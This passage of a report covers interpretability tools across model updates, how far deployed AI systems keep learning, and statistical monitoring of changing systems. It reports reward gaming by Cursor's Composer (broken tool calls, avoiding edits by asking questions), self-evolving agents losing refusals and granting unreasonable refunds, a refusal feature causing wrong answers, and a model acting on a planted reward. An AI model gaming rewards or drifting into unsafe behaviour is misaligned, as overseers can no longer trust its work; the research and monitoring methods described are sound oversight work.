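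Suppose last night's update to the bank's network gives $\delta = (0,\ 0,\ 0.6)$. The probe's weight on the third activation is 0.9, so the average shift adds 0.54 to the probe's sum. A shift of that size would raise the probe's estimate for the applicant from 73% to 82%. The new version apparently represents ethnic group more strongly than the old one, and the bank should find out why before releasing it.

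That calculation only covers properties for which the examiner already has a probe. To search more widely, she can train one sparse autoencoder on both checkpoints, with a shared list of features but a separate pattern for each version. If a feature's pattern almost vanishes in the old version, the update may have added that feature. But the penalty on using many features sometimes makes a shared feature look new, so she has to test each candidate.

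Diffing could also reduce update opacity. If the new version refuses an applicant whom the old one accepted, the examiner can run her file through both, copy the old version's activations into the new one a few at a time, and see which of them reverse the refusal. The result would concern the difference between the versions, though a loan officer would need someone to explain it in plain words.

The other methods also need to be checked again after an update, because researchers fit them to the activations of one checkpoint. An update can break them even if the network's outputs stay the same. If an engineer swapped two units in a layer along with all their connections, the network would produce the same outputs as before. But the activations in the earlier example would become $(0.5,\ 2,\ -1)$, and the probe's estimate would fall from 73% to 38%.

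| Method | What it needs | What it produces | After an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | Labelled examples and their activations | An estimate for one chosen property | Retest on the labelled examples, and refit if accuracy has fallen |
| Sparse autoencoder | A large set of activations | A list of features that people can name | Measure the copying error and recheck the names; retrain to find new concepts |
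| Attribution graph | One prompt, one answer and a set of features | A diagram of what led to the answer | Draw it again, after checking the features |
| Natural language autoencoder | Activations and two copies of the model | A short description for each token | Check reconstruction and known facts; retrain if either has got worse |
| Model diffing | Two checkpoints and a shared set of inputs | A list of candidate changes | Repeat for each new pair |

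A system that learns continuously has an advantage here over one that its developer replaces every year. Each night's update starts from the previous checkpoint, so most units probably keep their roles, whereas nothing ensures that a model retrained from scratch will arrange its units as the old one did. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues saw their tool transfer well between versions of a model that had received different further training, although they did not study this carefully. Cammarata followed single units through training and describes one that first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally the phrase "do it yourself". Such small changes can add up over hundreds of nights, so an examiner should also compare each version with the one originally released.

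### Testing whether a reading is true

An interpretation of a network's activity can be plausible but wrong. Descriptions from natural language autoencoders contain many false claims about the text the model was reading. For a text about Korean historical records, one description named a specific chronicle that the text did not mention. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues found that broad themes were right more often than details, and that a claim was more likely to be true if it recurred over several tokens. They could check these claims against the text, but nobody can check claims about what the model was thinking in the same way, and mistakes in those claims would matter most.

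*The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap*, a forum essay, objects that such a tool may invent the thoughts people use it to monitor. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues accept that this could happen, because the describing model is itself a large network that can draw its own inferences. Probes and sparse autoencoders are simpler, which leaves less room for invention, but a person can still mislabel a feature.

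Researchers test a reading by changing the activity it describes. If a feature really stands for a plan or a belief, altering it should alter the model's behaviour in a way that they can predict beforehand. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues tried this on a couplet whose first line ends "grab it". At the end of that line, the descriptions suggested that Opus 4.6 was already planning to rhyme with "rabbit". The researchers edited the description so that every mention of the rabbit became a mouse, rebuilt the activations from both texts and took the difference, $\Delta$. They then changed the model's real activations at that one point:

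$$h \rightarrow h + \alpha \lVert h \rVert \frac{\Delta}{\lVert \Delta \rVert}$$

The number $\alpha$ sets the strength of the edit. When the edit was strong enough, the model stopped using "rabbit" and most often ended the second line with "mouse" or "house". But the edit worked only about half the time, and some of the new lines made little sense.

The edited description contained the word "mouse", so the change might have made that word more likely even if the model had no plan. Another of their experiments avoids this weakness. They asked Opus 4.6 for a random odd number while its instructions included a formula that rewarded even ones, and it nearly always gave an even number. They then changed "reward" to "penalty" in the description and altered the activations to match. Odd answers became more common, and more so than after a random change to the activations. The new description did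 not favour any particular number, so this is better evidence that the model had represented the reward and was acting on it. However, the original behaviour was fragile, and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

The clearest numbers come from preliminary work by Goel, Gurnee and colleagues (2025), in *Circuits Updates*. Claude 3.5 Haiku correctly answered all 129 of their two-choice questions. When they added a sentence suggesting that the user meant to do harm, accuracy fell to 48.1%. They traced the errors to one feature associated with refusing requests, which seemed to keep the model from attending to the correct answer. Suppressing that feature alone brought accuracy back to 93%, which suggests that they had correctly identified the cause of most of the errors.

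These tests are better at supporting a reading than at refuting one. When the rabbit edit failed, the researchers could suggest that the plan was stored in another layer or spread over several tokens, and they may be right. But if researchers can explain away every failure, a false reading can survive many tests. A strong edit may also put the network into a state it never reaches in ordinary use, so the result reveals little about its normal behaviour. Researchers can guard against both problems by choosing the layer and strength and stating the expected result before they run the test.

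### From full explanation to partial

Many researchers originally aimed to reverse-engineer networks completely, listing every part of a model and explaining how the parts produce its behaviour. Two leading laboratories have now turned to more limited goals. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, writes that Anthropic's team has moved much of its effort to work that should help with safety immediately or within six to eighteen months. One reason is that the company needs to investigate real cases of bad behaviour by its models. Another is that newer models can solve more problems without writing out their reasoning, so people who read only the written reasoning may miss more.

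Google DeepMind's team had announced a similar change a year earlier. In *A Pragmatic Vision for Interpretability*, Nanda, Engels and colleagues (2025) report that near-complete reverse-engineering still seems far out of reach, though they do not rule it out or want everyone to stop trying. They spent much of 2024 on sparse autoencoders and judged progress mainly by how well the features copied the original activations. They now think this measure taught them little, because nobody knew how good a copy had to be before it was useful. They learned more from practical tests. For example, they had expected classifiers built on a few readable features to hold up better on unfamiliar data, but they mostly did not.

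They now begin with a task that has a measurable result and try simple methods first. Their main example is work at Anthropic, where researchers weakened a model's internal representation of being tested and then measured its behaviour again. According to Robert Wiblin, who interviewed him, Neel Nanda thinks the most ambitious version of the field is probably dead and sees no path to understanding deeply and reliably what AI systems are thinking.

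Some researchers think it is a mistake to judge interpretability by practical results. *The Pragmatic Interpretability Trap* argues that the work that survives will then be whatever beats simpler methods on a test, whether or not anyone understands the network better. A commenter on Nanda and colleagues' post made the related point that Newton and Darwin could not have said in advance what their discoveries would be good for. Cammarata thinks the prospects for reading whole networks are much better than the field had feared. OpenAI has held talks with Goodfire about an acquisition or partnership, and The Information's *The Controversial AI Interpretability Research that Caught Sam Altman's Eye* reports that OpenAI's chief executive was particularly interested in Cammarata's work.

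An auditor can use the tools before this dispute is settled. She could list a dozen properties that the bank's network must not rely on, such as ethnic group or religion, and build a probe for each. Probes run quickly, so she could repeat all twelve tests after every nightly update and use the slower methods only when a result changed. If a probe found a forbidden property, she would still have to alter the activations to learn whether the network was using it. She would also have no warning about a property missing from her list, which is the kind of gap that a complete explanation was meant to close.

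## How far deployed systems really keep learning

Repeating a dozen probes every night is only worthwhile if the system changes every night. Matthias expected machines that learn in use to become more common. Nobody seems to have counted them, but published accounts suggest that how much systems learn after deployment varies greatly by type. Many recommender systems learn continuously, while general chatbots mostly do not. A newer group of AI agents keep their parameters fixed and change through the notes they write.

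### A coding assistant that learns from its users

The clearest account of a language model learning from live use concerns Composer, the model inside the code editor Cursor. Composer reads a programmer's files, edits them and runs commands. Cursor trains it in simulated coding sessions before release, but it is much easier to simulate a computer than the person supervising it. The company therefore added a second stage of training on real use, which Jackson, Trapani and colleagues described in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* in March 2026. One cycle goes as follows:

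1. The editor records how users respond to the current checkpoint, over billions of tokens of use.
2. Software converts those responses into rewards, the scores that reinforcement learning tries to raise.
3. A training program adjusts all the model's weights to make well-rewarded behaviour more likely.
4. Cursor tests the new version for significant losses in performance. One of the tests, CursorBench, uses tasks from its own engineers' coding sessions.
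5. If the results are good, Cursor releases the new checkpoint, and the next cycle begins.

Cursor's training cycle takes about five hours, so a programmer could use several versions in a day. A short cycle helps because this kind of training works best when the feedback is about the version being trained. Older feedback can push a behaviour past the point where it helps.

Cursor measured the effect on Composer 1.5 with an A/B test, which compares users of two versions over the same period. The model's edits stayed in users' code 2.28% more often, users sent 3.13% fewer dissatisfied follow-up messages, and delays fell by 10.3%. If 80 of every 100 edits stayed with the old version, about 82 would stay with the new one. The gains are modest, and Cursor did not publish the number of users or any margins of error.

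### Two habits that nobody planned

Composer also picked up two habits that its makers did not want. Both came from the rewards, and a simpler Cursor model shows how such rewards work. That model, Tab, suggests the programmer's next edit and handles over 400 million requests a day. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, in *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL*, give a simplified version of its scoring: 0.75 for a suggestion that the user accepts, −0.25 for one she rejects, and 0 for showing nothing. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, the expected reward for showing a suggestion is

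$$0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25.$$

Training therefore favours showing a suggestion only when its chance of acceptance is above 25%, as the makers intended. After live training with a more complicated reward, Tab made 21% fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28% higher rate.

Composer acts through *tool calls*, short commands that open a file or run a program. Cursor originally discarded any training example with an invalid call. A valid attempt at a hard task could fail and be penalized, while a broken call scored nothing, and Composer began to produce broken calls on tasks where it was likely to fail. Discarding those examples could not have rewarded broken calls directly, but each penalty for a failed valid attempt made valid attempts less likely, which probably made broken calls more likely by comparison. Cursor fixed the problem by counting broken calls as bad examples.

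Composer's second habit was to ask clarifying questions when an edit was risky. Part of its reward depended on its edits, so it could avoid a penalty by not writing code. By Tab's scoring, an edit with a 20% chance of acceptance has an expected reward of −0.05, while a question would score 0. This habit was harder to spot than the first because Cursor does want Composer to ask questions when a request is ambiguous. However, nothing in the reward limited how often it asked them, and without intervention the rate of editing would have fallen steeply. Staff noticed the change through monitoring and altered the reward to stabilise the rate.

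Jackson and colleagues do not say whether the tests before each release missed the decline. The tests could have missed it if each drop was small, as with bio-creep in medical devices.

Matthias was right about prediction here, since Composer's developers did not foresee either habit. But they could explain both afterwards by working out what the reward encouraged, without inspecting the model's weights. This explains why training produced the habits, but not how the network decides that a task is risky. Still, they learned enough to know what to change, which is much more than Matthias's argument would lead one to expect.

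It is less clear that learning after release caused the surprise. Cursor's *Composer 2 Technical Report* (2026) describes similar oddities during simulated training, before any customer was involved. The model began to leave long passages of reasoning in code comments or to use only the terminal, and Cursor added rewards to correct this. Reinforcement learning produces unplanned behaviour in both simulated and live training, but in live training customers may encounter it before the developer's staff do.

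Jackson and colleagues see an advantage in learning from real users, because people trying to get work done will complain about a model that games its rewards, whereas in a simulation the model just gets a higher score. Programmers do notice when an edit is missing. But the argument fails for faults that users enjoy, such as the flattery that followed OpenAI's GPT-4o update of April 2025. The two habits on record are also only the ones that Cursor noticed and chose to publish, so there may be others.

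### Recommenders that never stop training

A *recommender system* chooses which videos, adverts or products to show each person. Its operators have a strong reason to keep training it, because a video posted an hour ago has almost no history for a model to use. *CS3* (2026) reports that one such system takes thirty minutes to an hour to go from showing an item to using an updated model. The paper describes this kind of learning as widely adopted in the industry.

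*TAGR* (2026) describes one of the largest examples, the model that picks live-stream adverts on the Chinese video app Kuaishou, which has more than 400 million daily users. The model trains continually on a stream of requests and reactions, and the operator periodically copies the new parameters to the computers that serve users. A second model, which learns from the same stream, estimates engagement and commercial value, and its estimates help to train the first. An auditor who wanted to know why the adverts had changed would have to check whether the second model's estimates had changed too.

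Instagram's video feed, Reels, updates faster still. Its model ranks videos using a stored list of 512 numbers for each one. *Memory Layer* (Na, Yin and colleagues, 2026) reports that Meta now sends newly trained lists to the serving computers every 15 seconds. The lag between training and use for new videos fell from about five minutes to about twenty seconds, and engagement with new videos rose by 5% to 6%. The system has run in production since late 2025.

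Recovering an earlier state of such a system is difficult. On Reels, each new list of numbers overwrites the old one, and when the table is full, the system drops the entries for the videos that have gone unused longest. A full backup may also be impractical. *Near-Zero-Overhead Freshness for Recommendation Systems via Inference-Side Model Updates* (2025) gives the example of a 200-terabyte recommender that takes more than four hours to copy over a fast data-centre network. One copy would take up more space than a year of nightly checkpoints for the 100-billion-parameter language model discussed earlier. An operator could instead log the numbers behind each ranking, but it would have to do so when the system produces the ranking.

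These systems come closest to Matthias's lift of any in wide use. But a poor choice of video usually wastes only a few seconds of the viewer's time, so the missing records have attracted less attention than they would in a hospital.

### Chatbots that stay the same between releases

According to S&P Global, most generative AI in use does not update its weights while working, despite the popular impression that it does. The forum essay *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* goes further and says that no frontier model can learn by updating its weights during use. Transformer's *Teaching AI to learn* explains that praising a model during a chat doesn't change its weights, because developers freeze them at release. The article considers this fortunate for now, because if every comment changed the model, malicious users could teach it racism and well-meaning ones would probably make it forget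 its original training.

Conversations can still influence the next release, because developers collect feedback and train the new model on it. The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative's *When AI Systems Learn During Deployment, Our Safety Evaluations Break* contrasts this with an imagined "CodeBot" whose weights change whenever a user accepts, rejects or corrects a suggestion.

Composer falls between the two. Each checkpoint stays frozen while people use it, and Cursor tests the next one before release. That pause lets Cursor's staff refuse a bad checkpoint, but it is much less useful to an outside auditor whose examination takes three days.

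Companies that build on other firms' models usually do not train them. Pan, Arabzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring Agents in Production*, interviewed the teams behind 20 AI *agents*, systems that use tools to carry out a task in several steps. Fourteen teams used existing models unchanged. Five adjusted the weights with examples of good answers, in some cases only for certain clients, and one used a model trained by reinforcement learning. Several teams said such training took a lot of work and they had to repeat it whenever the underlying model changed.

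Even the six teams that used tuned models may not have been running systems that learned in use, since a team can tune a model once and then freeze it. The interviews suggest that continuous training is uncommon among business agents, but Pan and colleagues warn against using their figures to estimate how common a practice is. They found many of the teams through their own contacts and finished collecting data in November 2025.

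More companies can now keep training their systems after deployment. Cognition, which makes coding tools as Cursor does, says that feedback from production directly drives its training runs, and RLinf's *A First Look at the "Last Mile" of Agent Deployment* offers open-source software for reproducing Cursor's method. Outside language models, Automation World's *Deep Learning Software Upgrade* (2026) reports that the machine-vision company MVTec has added a continual-learning feature to help its software adapt to changing production lines. The announcement gives no figure for how many factories will turn the feature on.

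### Agents that change through what they remember

An agent with frozen weights might save notes, as the bank's loan assistant did. It might also revise its standing instructions or write a small program to reuse. *Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (2026) calls an agent *self-evolving* if it makes such updates itself while running. This approach suits companies that rent a model and cannot change its weights. The feedback an agent learns from can be very simple. In one experiment in *Learning on the Job* (2026), the agent received only a yes or no after each task, depending on whether it had left a database in the right state.

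These agents can become less likely to refuse harmful requests as they gain experience. In *Your Agent May Misevolve*, Shao, Ren and colleagues (2025) had a coding agent solve ordinary software problems for three rounds and save the strategies that worked. They then asked it to write harmful code, first without the saved strategies and then with them. With the strategies, the agent refused 54.4% of requests, down from 99.4%, and succeeded in producing harmful code for 20.6%, up from 0.6%. For the remaining quarter, it neither refused nor succeeded. When the researchers told the agent to treat its memories as reference material and decide for itself, the refusal rate rose only to 66.9%.

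They also simulated a customer-service agent for 100 rounds, testing it on ten requests after every tenth round. Its behaviour was stable until round 60, when it suddenly became much worse. The logs showed that, between rounds 50 and 60, the agent had granted an unreasonable refund and received a high rating, after which it associated refunds with good ratings. As with Composer, the researchers could trace the fault afterwards, which was easier here because the agent's memories were in ordinary language. The result shows that a sudden change can happen, but one simulation with ten test requests isn't enough to estimate how often.

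*On Safety Risks in Experience-Driven Self-Evolving Agents* (Zhao, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) reports that agents carried out more harmful tasks when given memories drawn only from harmless ones. Longer prompts can make a model less careful whatever they contain, so the researchers also tested extra instructions of the same length to see whether length explained the lost refusals. GPT-4o carried out 37% of a set of harmful web tasks without memories, 51% with them and 38% with the extra instructions. For Claude Sonnet 4.5 the figures were 17%, 22% and 17%. The content of the memories therefore caused most of the increase. Zhao and colleagues think this is because a record of finished tasks shows an agent how to proceed but never when to stop.

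All seven tested models became less safe, and none returned to its starting level with more experience. Safety declined further in runs of more than 800 steps. Memories of refusing harmful tasks reduced the problem, but they also made agents refuse harmless tasks.

*SEABench* (Das, Viswanathan and colleagues, 2026) tested newer models in a more realistic setting, a personal assistant with access to a fictional user's email, calendar, finances and health records. Each agent first did ordinary tasks and could revise its instructions, memory or tools. The researchers then switched learning off and gave it new tasks that it could complete safely. They also ran an unchanged copy of each agent for comparison. Learning raised the completion rate from 35.7% to 47.2%. But what they had learned caused the agents to fail 316 of 720 safety tests, while the unchanged copies failed none.

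That zero results partly from the method, because a program had searched for tests that the unchanged agent would pass and the changed one would fail. A fairer comparison includes every version of the tasks that the search tried. In that comparison, the agents that learned behaved unsafely in 32% of 3,435 attempts and the unchanged ones in 24%. These figures still come from a search for unsafe behavior, so they do not estimate how often an ordinary user would encounter it.

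Agents that revised their tools did worst, failing 56% of their tests. One agent wrote a tool that hid sensitive details only on request, when it should have hidden them by default. An examiner could find that fault by reading the tool's code, but might miss it by reading only the agent's reasoning when it uses the tool, because that reasoning can look harmless.

The owner can undo such changes by restoring an earlier copy of the agent's files, if one exists. Otherwise, the original information may be lost. Many agents save space by summarising their notes and later summarising the summaries. *Governing Evolving Memory in LLM Agents* (2026) describes how the contents drift as a result. A note that a customer slightly prefers email could become a rule never to telephone her.

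### What a count would need

| System | What changes | How often | Can an earlier state be recovered? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Large recommender | Parameters and stored representations of items | Every few seconds to every hour | Only if the operator saves copies, which can be enormous |
| Cursor's Composer | All the weights | As often as every five hours | Yes, if Cursor keeps the old checkpoints |
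| General chatbot | Weights, at a new release; instructions and saved notes in between | Weights every few months; the rest at any time | Weights, by the developer; notes and instructions only if someone saved them |
| Agent with a memory | Notes, standing instructions and tools | After any task | Yes, if the owner keeps dated copies of its files; summaries alone are not enough |
| Regulated medical device | Usually nothing between authorised versions | At each authorised update | Yes, if the maker archives each version |

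How common continuous learning is depends on whether we count systems or decisions. Systems that update their own weights in use appear to be rare among business agents and chatbots. But they may well make most of the decisions, because Reels alone scores about a thousand videos each time it prepares a selection for someone. Counting agents with memories as continuous learners would raise both figures, but nobody has published how many companies let their agents rewrite their own instructions.

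A short public statement from each system's operator would settle most questions about how far the system keeps learning. It would list which parts can change without a person's approval, how often changes reach users, how many people or decisions they affect each day, and how long the operator keeps earlier versions. None of this requires publishing weights or training data, and Cursor and Meta have already disclosed some of it voluntarily. The EU's AI Act requires documentation of planned changes to high-risk systems, but most video feeds and coding assistants are not in that category.

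Operators that test before each release could also report how many checkpoints they rejected and why. Cursor has described its tests but not how often a checkpoint fails them. Rejecting one in ten would mean that the tests catch many bad updates. If Cursor has never rejected one, either the training is very reliable or the tests are too easy, and outsiders cannot tell which.

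## Whether measurement can keep pace with a changing system

A release test can be too easy to pass because its questions are easy or because it uses too few cases to reveal a difference. The number of cases needed can be calculated, but it is hard to reach when a system changes often. Suppose a hospital uses software to read scans and accepts a 1% error rate. In one batch of 1,000 scans, the software gets 15 wrong. It may have got worse, or the extra errors may be due to chance. A statistical test cannot settle this for certain, but it can limit how often the hospital draws the wrong conclusion.

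### How many cases a test needs

The hospital first chooses how much risk of error to accept. It might tolerate a 5% chance of a false alarm while the true failure rate is still 1%, and want an 80% chance of an alarm if the rate has risen to 1.5%. With $p_0 = 0.01$ and $p_1 = 0.015$, a standard formula gives the number of cases:

$$n = \left(\frac{1.645\sqrt{p_0(1-p_0)} + 0.842\sqrt{p_1(1-p_1)}}{p_1 - p_0}\right)^2 \approx 2{,}830$$

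The numbers 1.645 and 0.842 are the bell-curve values for the 5% and the 80%. In 2,830 scans, the hospital should expect about 28 failures at the permitted rate and about 42 at the higher one. It raises the alarm if it counts more than 37.

Each scan also needs a *label*, a correct answer established independently, for instance through a specialist's second reading. If specialists label 500 scans a day, the test takes nearly six days. A system updated every five hours, as Cursor's Composer can be, would go through about 27 versions in that time. Each version would read about 104 of the labelled scans. The expected number of failures is one at the permitted rate and one or two at the higher rate, a difference too small for any test to detect reliably. Smaller rises take much longer to detect. A rise to 1.25% needs about 10,600 labelled scans, or three weeks.

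This delay applies only to fresh evidence. The hospital can also keep a few thousand old scans with known diagnoses and run every new version on them before release, which might take minutes. Such a test can catch an update that makes the software worse, but it cannot show how the software performs with a new scanner or a new disease. Measurement can therefore keep pace with changes in the software more easily than with changes in the world.

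Large consumer systems collect user reactions much faster. Cursor's Tab model gets so many requests that its makers could gather 2,830 acceptances and rejections within seconds. But a programmer may accept a suggestion that contains a security flaw, and the flaw may go unnoticed for months.

### A test that people can check at any time

The hospital won't want to wait six days to look at the results. But with an ordinary test, every extra look is another chance for a false alarm. If the hospital ran a separate test with a 5% false-alarm rate on each of the 27 versions, it would have a 75% chance of at least one alarm even if nothing was wrong.

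A *sequential test* avoids this problem. *Auditing Fairness by Betting* (Chugg, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues, 2023) describes one for checking whether a model treats two groups alike, and the same idea works for a single failure rate. An imaginary sceptic starts with a stake of 1 and bets on every scan that the software fails too often. Each failure multiplies her stake by 1.5, and each success by about 0.995. The hospital raises the alarm if the stake reaches 20.

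The multipliers compare the two failure rates: 1.5 is 1.5% divided by 1%, and 0.995 is roughly 98.5% divided by 99%. If the true rate is exactly 1%, the bet is fair, because the average multiplier is

$$0.01 \times 1.5 + 0.99 \times \frac{0.985}{0.99} = 1.$$

If the true rate is lower, the sceptic loses money on average.

This keeps the chance of a false alarm at or below 5%, however often the hospital looks. Suppose 1,000 hospitals each start with a stake of 1, run the test on software that stays within the limit, and stop if their stake reaches 20. None of the bets is in their favour, so their expected total never rises above 1,000. If more than 50 hospitals were expected to reach 20, those hospitals alone would be expected to hold more than 1,000. So at most 50 in 1,000, or 5%, can be expected ever to raise a false alarm. Mathematicians call this result Ville's inequality.

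If the failure rate rises to 1.5%, the logarithm of the stake grows by about 0.0011 per scan on average:

$$0.015 \ln 1.5 + 0.985 \ln \frac{0.985}{0.99} \approx 0.0011$$

The alarm requires growth of $\ln 20$, or about 3, which takes about 2,740 scans on average. The true average is slightly higher, because the last failure usually pushes the stake above 20. The sequential test is therefore about as slow as the ordinary one for a small rise. It is much faster for a large rise, because the hospital can stop as soon as the evidence is strong enough.

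| True failure rate | Average scans before the alarm | Time at 500 labelled scans a day | Versions in that time, at one every five hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5% | 2,740 | 5.5 days | 26 |
| 2% | 950 | 2 days | 9 |
| 3% | 410 | 20 hours | 4 |
| 5% | 190 | 9 hours | 2 |
| 10% | 80 | 4 hours | Fewer than 1 |

Chugg and colleagues compared their betting test with repeated ordinary tests on data about credit, income and health insurance. Uncorrected ordinary tests occasionally detected unfairness faster, but only with false-alarm rates above 50%. Corrected tests kept false alarms down but usually took longer. When the researchers replaced a fair model with an unfair one partway through, even the corrected tests sometimes exceeded the permitted false-alarm rate, while the betting test stayed within it.

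The betting test remains valid when the system changes. It assumes only that a system within its limit has at most a 1% chance of failing on the next scan, whatever happened before and whichever version of the system reads the scan. Because the limit stays at 1%, the test can also catch a gradual decline like bio-creep once the failure rate is far enough above 1%.

However, an alarm applies to the whole stream of scans and doesn't identify the version that failed. If one version does badly for five hours and the next is better, the hospital may never get an alarm, because Chugg and colleagues guarantee detection only when a problem persists.

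Saved checkpoints can help find the faulty version. After an alarm, the hospital can test each of the 26 versions on all 2,740 labelled scans instead of 104. This works because the correct diagnosis does not depend on what the software said. It would not work for a video feed, where people's reactions depend on which videos they saw.

A long period of good performance can also delay the alarm. After ten days at exactly 1%, the sceptic's stake will typically have shrunk to less than 0.01. If the rate then rises to 1.5%, she needs about 7,100 more scans to reach 20, which takes two weeks instead of five or six days. The hospital could reset the stake to 1 whenever it falls below 1, but if it does this indefinitely, a false alarm will eventually occur. Chugg and colleagues instead adjust the size of each bet according to past results. They prove that, up to a constant factor, detection then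 takes no longer than if the test had begun when the problem did.

### No failures, rare harms and small groups

If a test of $n$ cases finds no failures, the hospital can be 95% confident that the failure rate is below $3/n$. This *rule of three* follows because a system with failure rate $p$ gets through $n$ cases without a failure with probability $(1-p)^n$, which drops to 5% when $np$ is about 3.

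By this rule, 300 scans without a failure show that the failure rate is probably below 1%. One version reads only 104 scans in five hours, and if none fail, they show only that the rate is probably below about 2.9%. To check that a harm happens no more than once in 100,000 cases, the hospital would need 300,000 labelled cases without an instance of it. That would take 600 days, during which the system would go through 2,880 versions. Where a fixed rule can prevent a rare harm, like the bank's cap on loan size, checking the code is much better than counting failures.

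Small groups cause a similar delay. If 5% of patients belong to a group, the hospital gets only 25 labelled scans from that group a day, so a test on 2,830 of them takes almost four months.

An overall figure can also hide serious harm to a group. If the failure rate for this group rises from 1% to 5% and stays at 1% for everyone else, the overall rate is only 1.2%. The sceptic's bets are designed to detect a rate of 1.5%, so at 1.2% her stake tends to shrink and the hospital will probably never get an alarm. A separate test for the group would need about 190 of its scans, or eight days, to detect the increase.

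The hospital could run separate tests for twenty groups, but this would give it twenty chances of a false alarm. To keep the total risk at 5%, it would have to raise the threshold for each group from 20 to 400. The average delay would rise from eight days to about fifteen. The hospital would also have to record which groups its patients belong to and decide in advance which groups to watch.

### When the answers come late

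Instacart's model predicted whether an item would be on a shop's shelf, and when the score was low, the app suggested choosing a replacement. The people who collected the orders marked each item "found" or "not found" as they shopped, so the company quickly got labels to learn from. According to Vanian (2020), in *How Instacart fixed its A.I. and keeps up with the coronavirus pandemic*, a fall in the model's accuracy measure from 93% to 61% in March 2020 alerted the engineers to the problem.

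A drop of that size would be obvious within a few dozen items, although Brecker and colleagues suggest that Instacart noticed it too late. Repairing the model was harder than detecting the drop. Instacart began to train the model on at most ten days of data instead of several weeks, and to update its predictions every hour instead of every three, but by June the measure had recovered only to about 85%. Instacart later explained that stock levels were changing too rapidly for its model's design to keep up easily. Using only recent data gives a more current but noisier picture, and monitoring a model involves the same trade-off.

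The property company Zillow bought homes at prices based on forecasts of what they would later sell for, so it had to wait much longer, until it sold each home, to learn whether the forecast was right. Michigan Public (2021) reported that Zillow bought 9,680 homes in the third quarter of 2021 and sold 3,032. Zillow then reduced the value of its homes by about 304 million dollars because it had paid more than it now expected to sell them for (Zillow Group, 2021). The reduction equals about 31,000 dollars for every home it bought that quarter. The company expected to lose another 240 to 265 million dollars, mainly on homes it had yet to buy, and it closed its home-buying business.

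Brecker and colleagues say Zillow lost money because it had not adjusted its model to the market and was late to detect the drift. Zillow's announcement doesn't mention drift, and its chief executive blamed house prices that were far less predictable than the company had expected. If he was right, better monitoring would not have made the forecasts accurate, although it might have led Zillow to cut its purchases sooner. On either account, Zillow was buying homes about three times as fast as it was selling them and learning whether its forecasts were right.

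When outcomes take a long time to arrive, monitors often track an earlier measure instead. *Clinical artificial intelligence quality improvement* gives the example of a model that predicts whether patients will survive for 30 days. If the model were updated every five hours, it would go through 144 versions before the first outcome was known. The paper suggests measuring how well the model predicts survival to day five, as a "canary". This shortens the delay, but it could miss a decline in the model's performance that affects only predictions of deaths after day five.

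A hospital can also monitor the software's inputs, which requires no labels. But patients may become older on average without the software making more mistakes. *Evidence Sufficiency Under Delayed Ground Truth* (2026) emphasizes distinguishing harmful changes in the data from harmless ones, since responding to every change would be expensive. The software can also start making more mistakes while the inputs look the same, as with the bank's applicants in a recession.

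### Filling in missing answers

Labels can also be missing because specialists are expensive. Zhang, Cai and colleagues (2026), in *Prediction-Powered Risk Monitoring of Deployed Models for Detecting Harmful Distribution Shifts*, combine a few human labels with many that a second model produces. In its simplest form, their estimate of the failure rate is

$$\text{machine rate on unlabelled cases} + \big(\text{human rate} - \text{machine rate}\big)\text{ on labelled cases.}$$

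Suppose the second model checks 10,000 scans and counts failures in 1.0% of them. On another 500 scans, it counts 6 failures (1.2%) where specialists find 9 (1.8%). Adding this difference of 0.6 percentage points to the 1.0% gives an estimate of 1.6% for all the scans.

This estimate is right on average even if the second model is poor, as long as the specialists' scans are a random sample. A poor model makes the estimate noisier, so Zhang and colleagues adjust how much they rely on the model. They tested the method on image classification, language models and telecommunications, and report faster and more accurate detection than with earlier methods.

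Some tests raise an alarm when the average failure rate since monitoring began goes too high. If the system keeps changing, good early results can hide later failures. Suppose a hospital wants an alarm when the average reaches 1.25%, and the failure rate is 1% for 100 days and then 1.5%. The average takes another 100 days to reach 1.25%, even with perfect labels. *Monitoring Risks in Test-Time Adaptation* (2025) uses the same kind of average for models that adapt themselves in use. The hospital could start a new average every week, but it would then have less data for each one.

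### Warnings that prevent what they predict

Some labels are misleading because people act on the prediction. Suppose software warns doctors about 100 of 1,000 patients, and 40 of those 100 would deteriorate without treatment. The doctors treat all 100 and prevent 30 of the 40 from deteriorating. Of the 900 patients without a warning, 10 deteriorate.

| | If nobody had acted on the warnings | What the hospital sees |
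|---|---|---|
| Patients with a warning who deteriorate | 40 of 100 | 10 of 100 |
| Patients without a warning who deteriorate | 10 of 900 | 10 of 900 |
| Share of warnings that look correct | 40% | 10% |
| Share of deteriorating patients who had a warning | 80% | 50% |

In the hospital's records, the warnings about the 30 patients whom the doctors saved look like false alarms. The software seems to have become much worse, although its predictions are as good as before. If it were retrained on these records every night, it would learn that such patients are fairly safe and might stop warning about them. The pneumonia model in Caruana's example made the same mistake about patients with asthma.

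Ansari, Baur and Admon (2026) measured this effect in simulations in *Post-Market Surveillance of Predictive Decision Support Tools*. When warnings raised the share of patients who got treatment by 16 percentage points, the software's measured sensitivity was about 40% too low, and the share of warnings that looked correct was about 65% too low. The bias grows as the treatment becomes more effective, so a hospital might abandon its software because it works well. *On Continuous Monitoring of Risk Violations under Unknown Shift* (2025) cites the related argument that a change in the data can be a sign of success, because a useful model should affect the world.

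A hospital could get true labels by withholding warnings about a random group of patients, but this is hard to justify once doctors rely on the warnings. It could instead track whether fewer patients deteriorate overall. But that number may fail to fall because doctors ignore the warnings or have no effective treatment, or it may fall because of the season.

Ansari and colleagues propose correcting the figures with an estimate of what the treatment achieved. In the example, treatment lowers the risk of the patients who get it by 30 percentage points, and the warnings lead to treatment for an extra 10% of all patients. The software therefore changes the overall rate of deterioration by $-0.3 \times 0.1 = -0.03$. The corrected share of correct warnings is the observed share minus this change, divided by the share of patients with a warning:

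$$0.10 - \frac{-0.03}{0.10} = 0.40$$

This recovers the true 40%. In the simulations, the corrected figures closely followed the true ones. A real hospital, however, would first have to know how well the treatment works. Sicker patients are more likely to get treatment, so simply comparing treated and untreated patients would give the wrong estimate, and no test can prove that the researchers have allowed for every such difference. The method also covers only yes-or-no outcomes with one prediction per patient.

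### When the monitor and the system share their feedback

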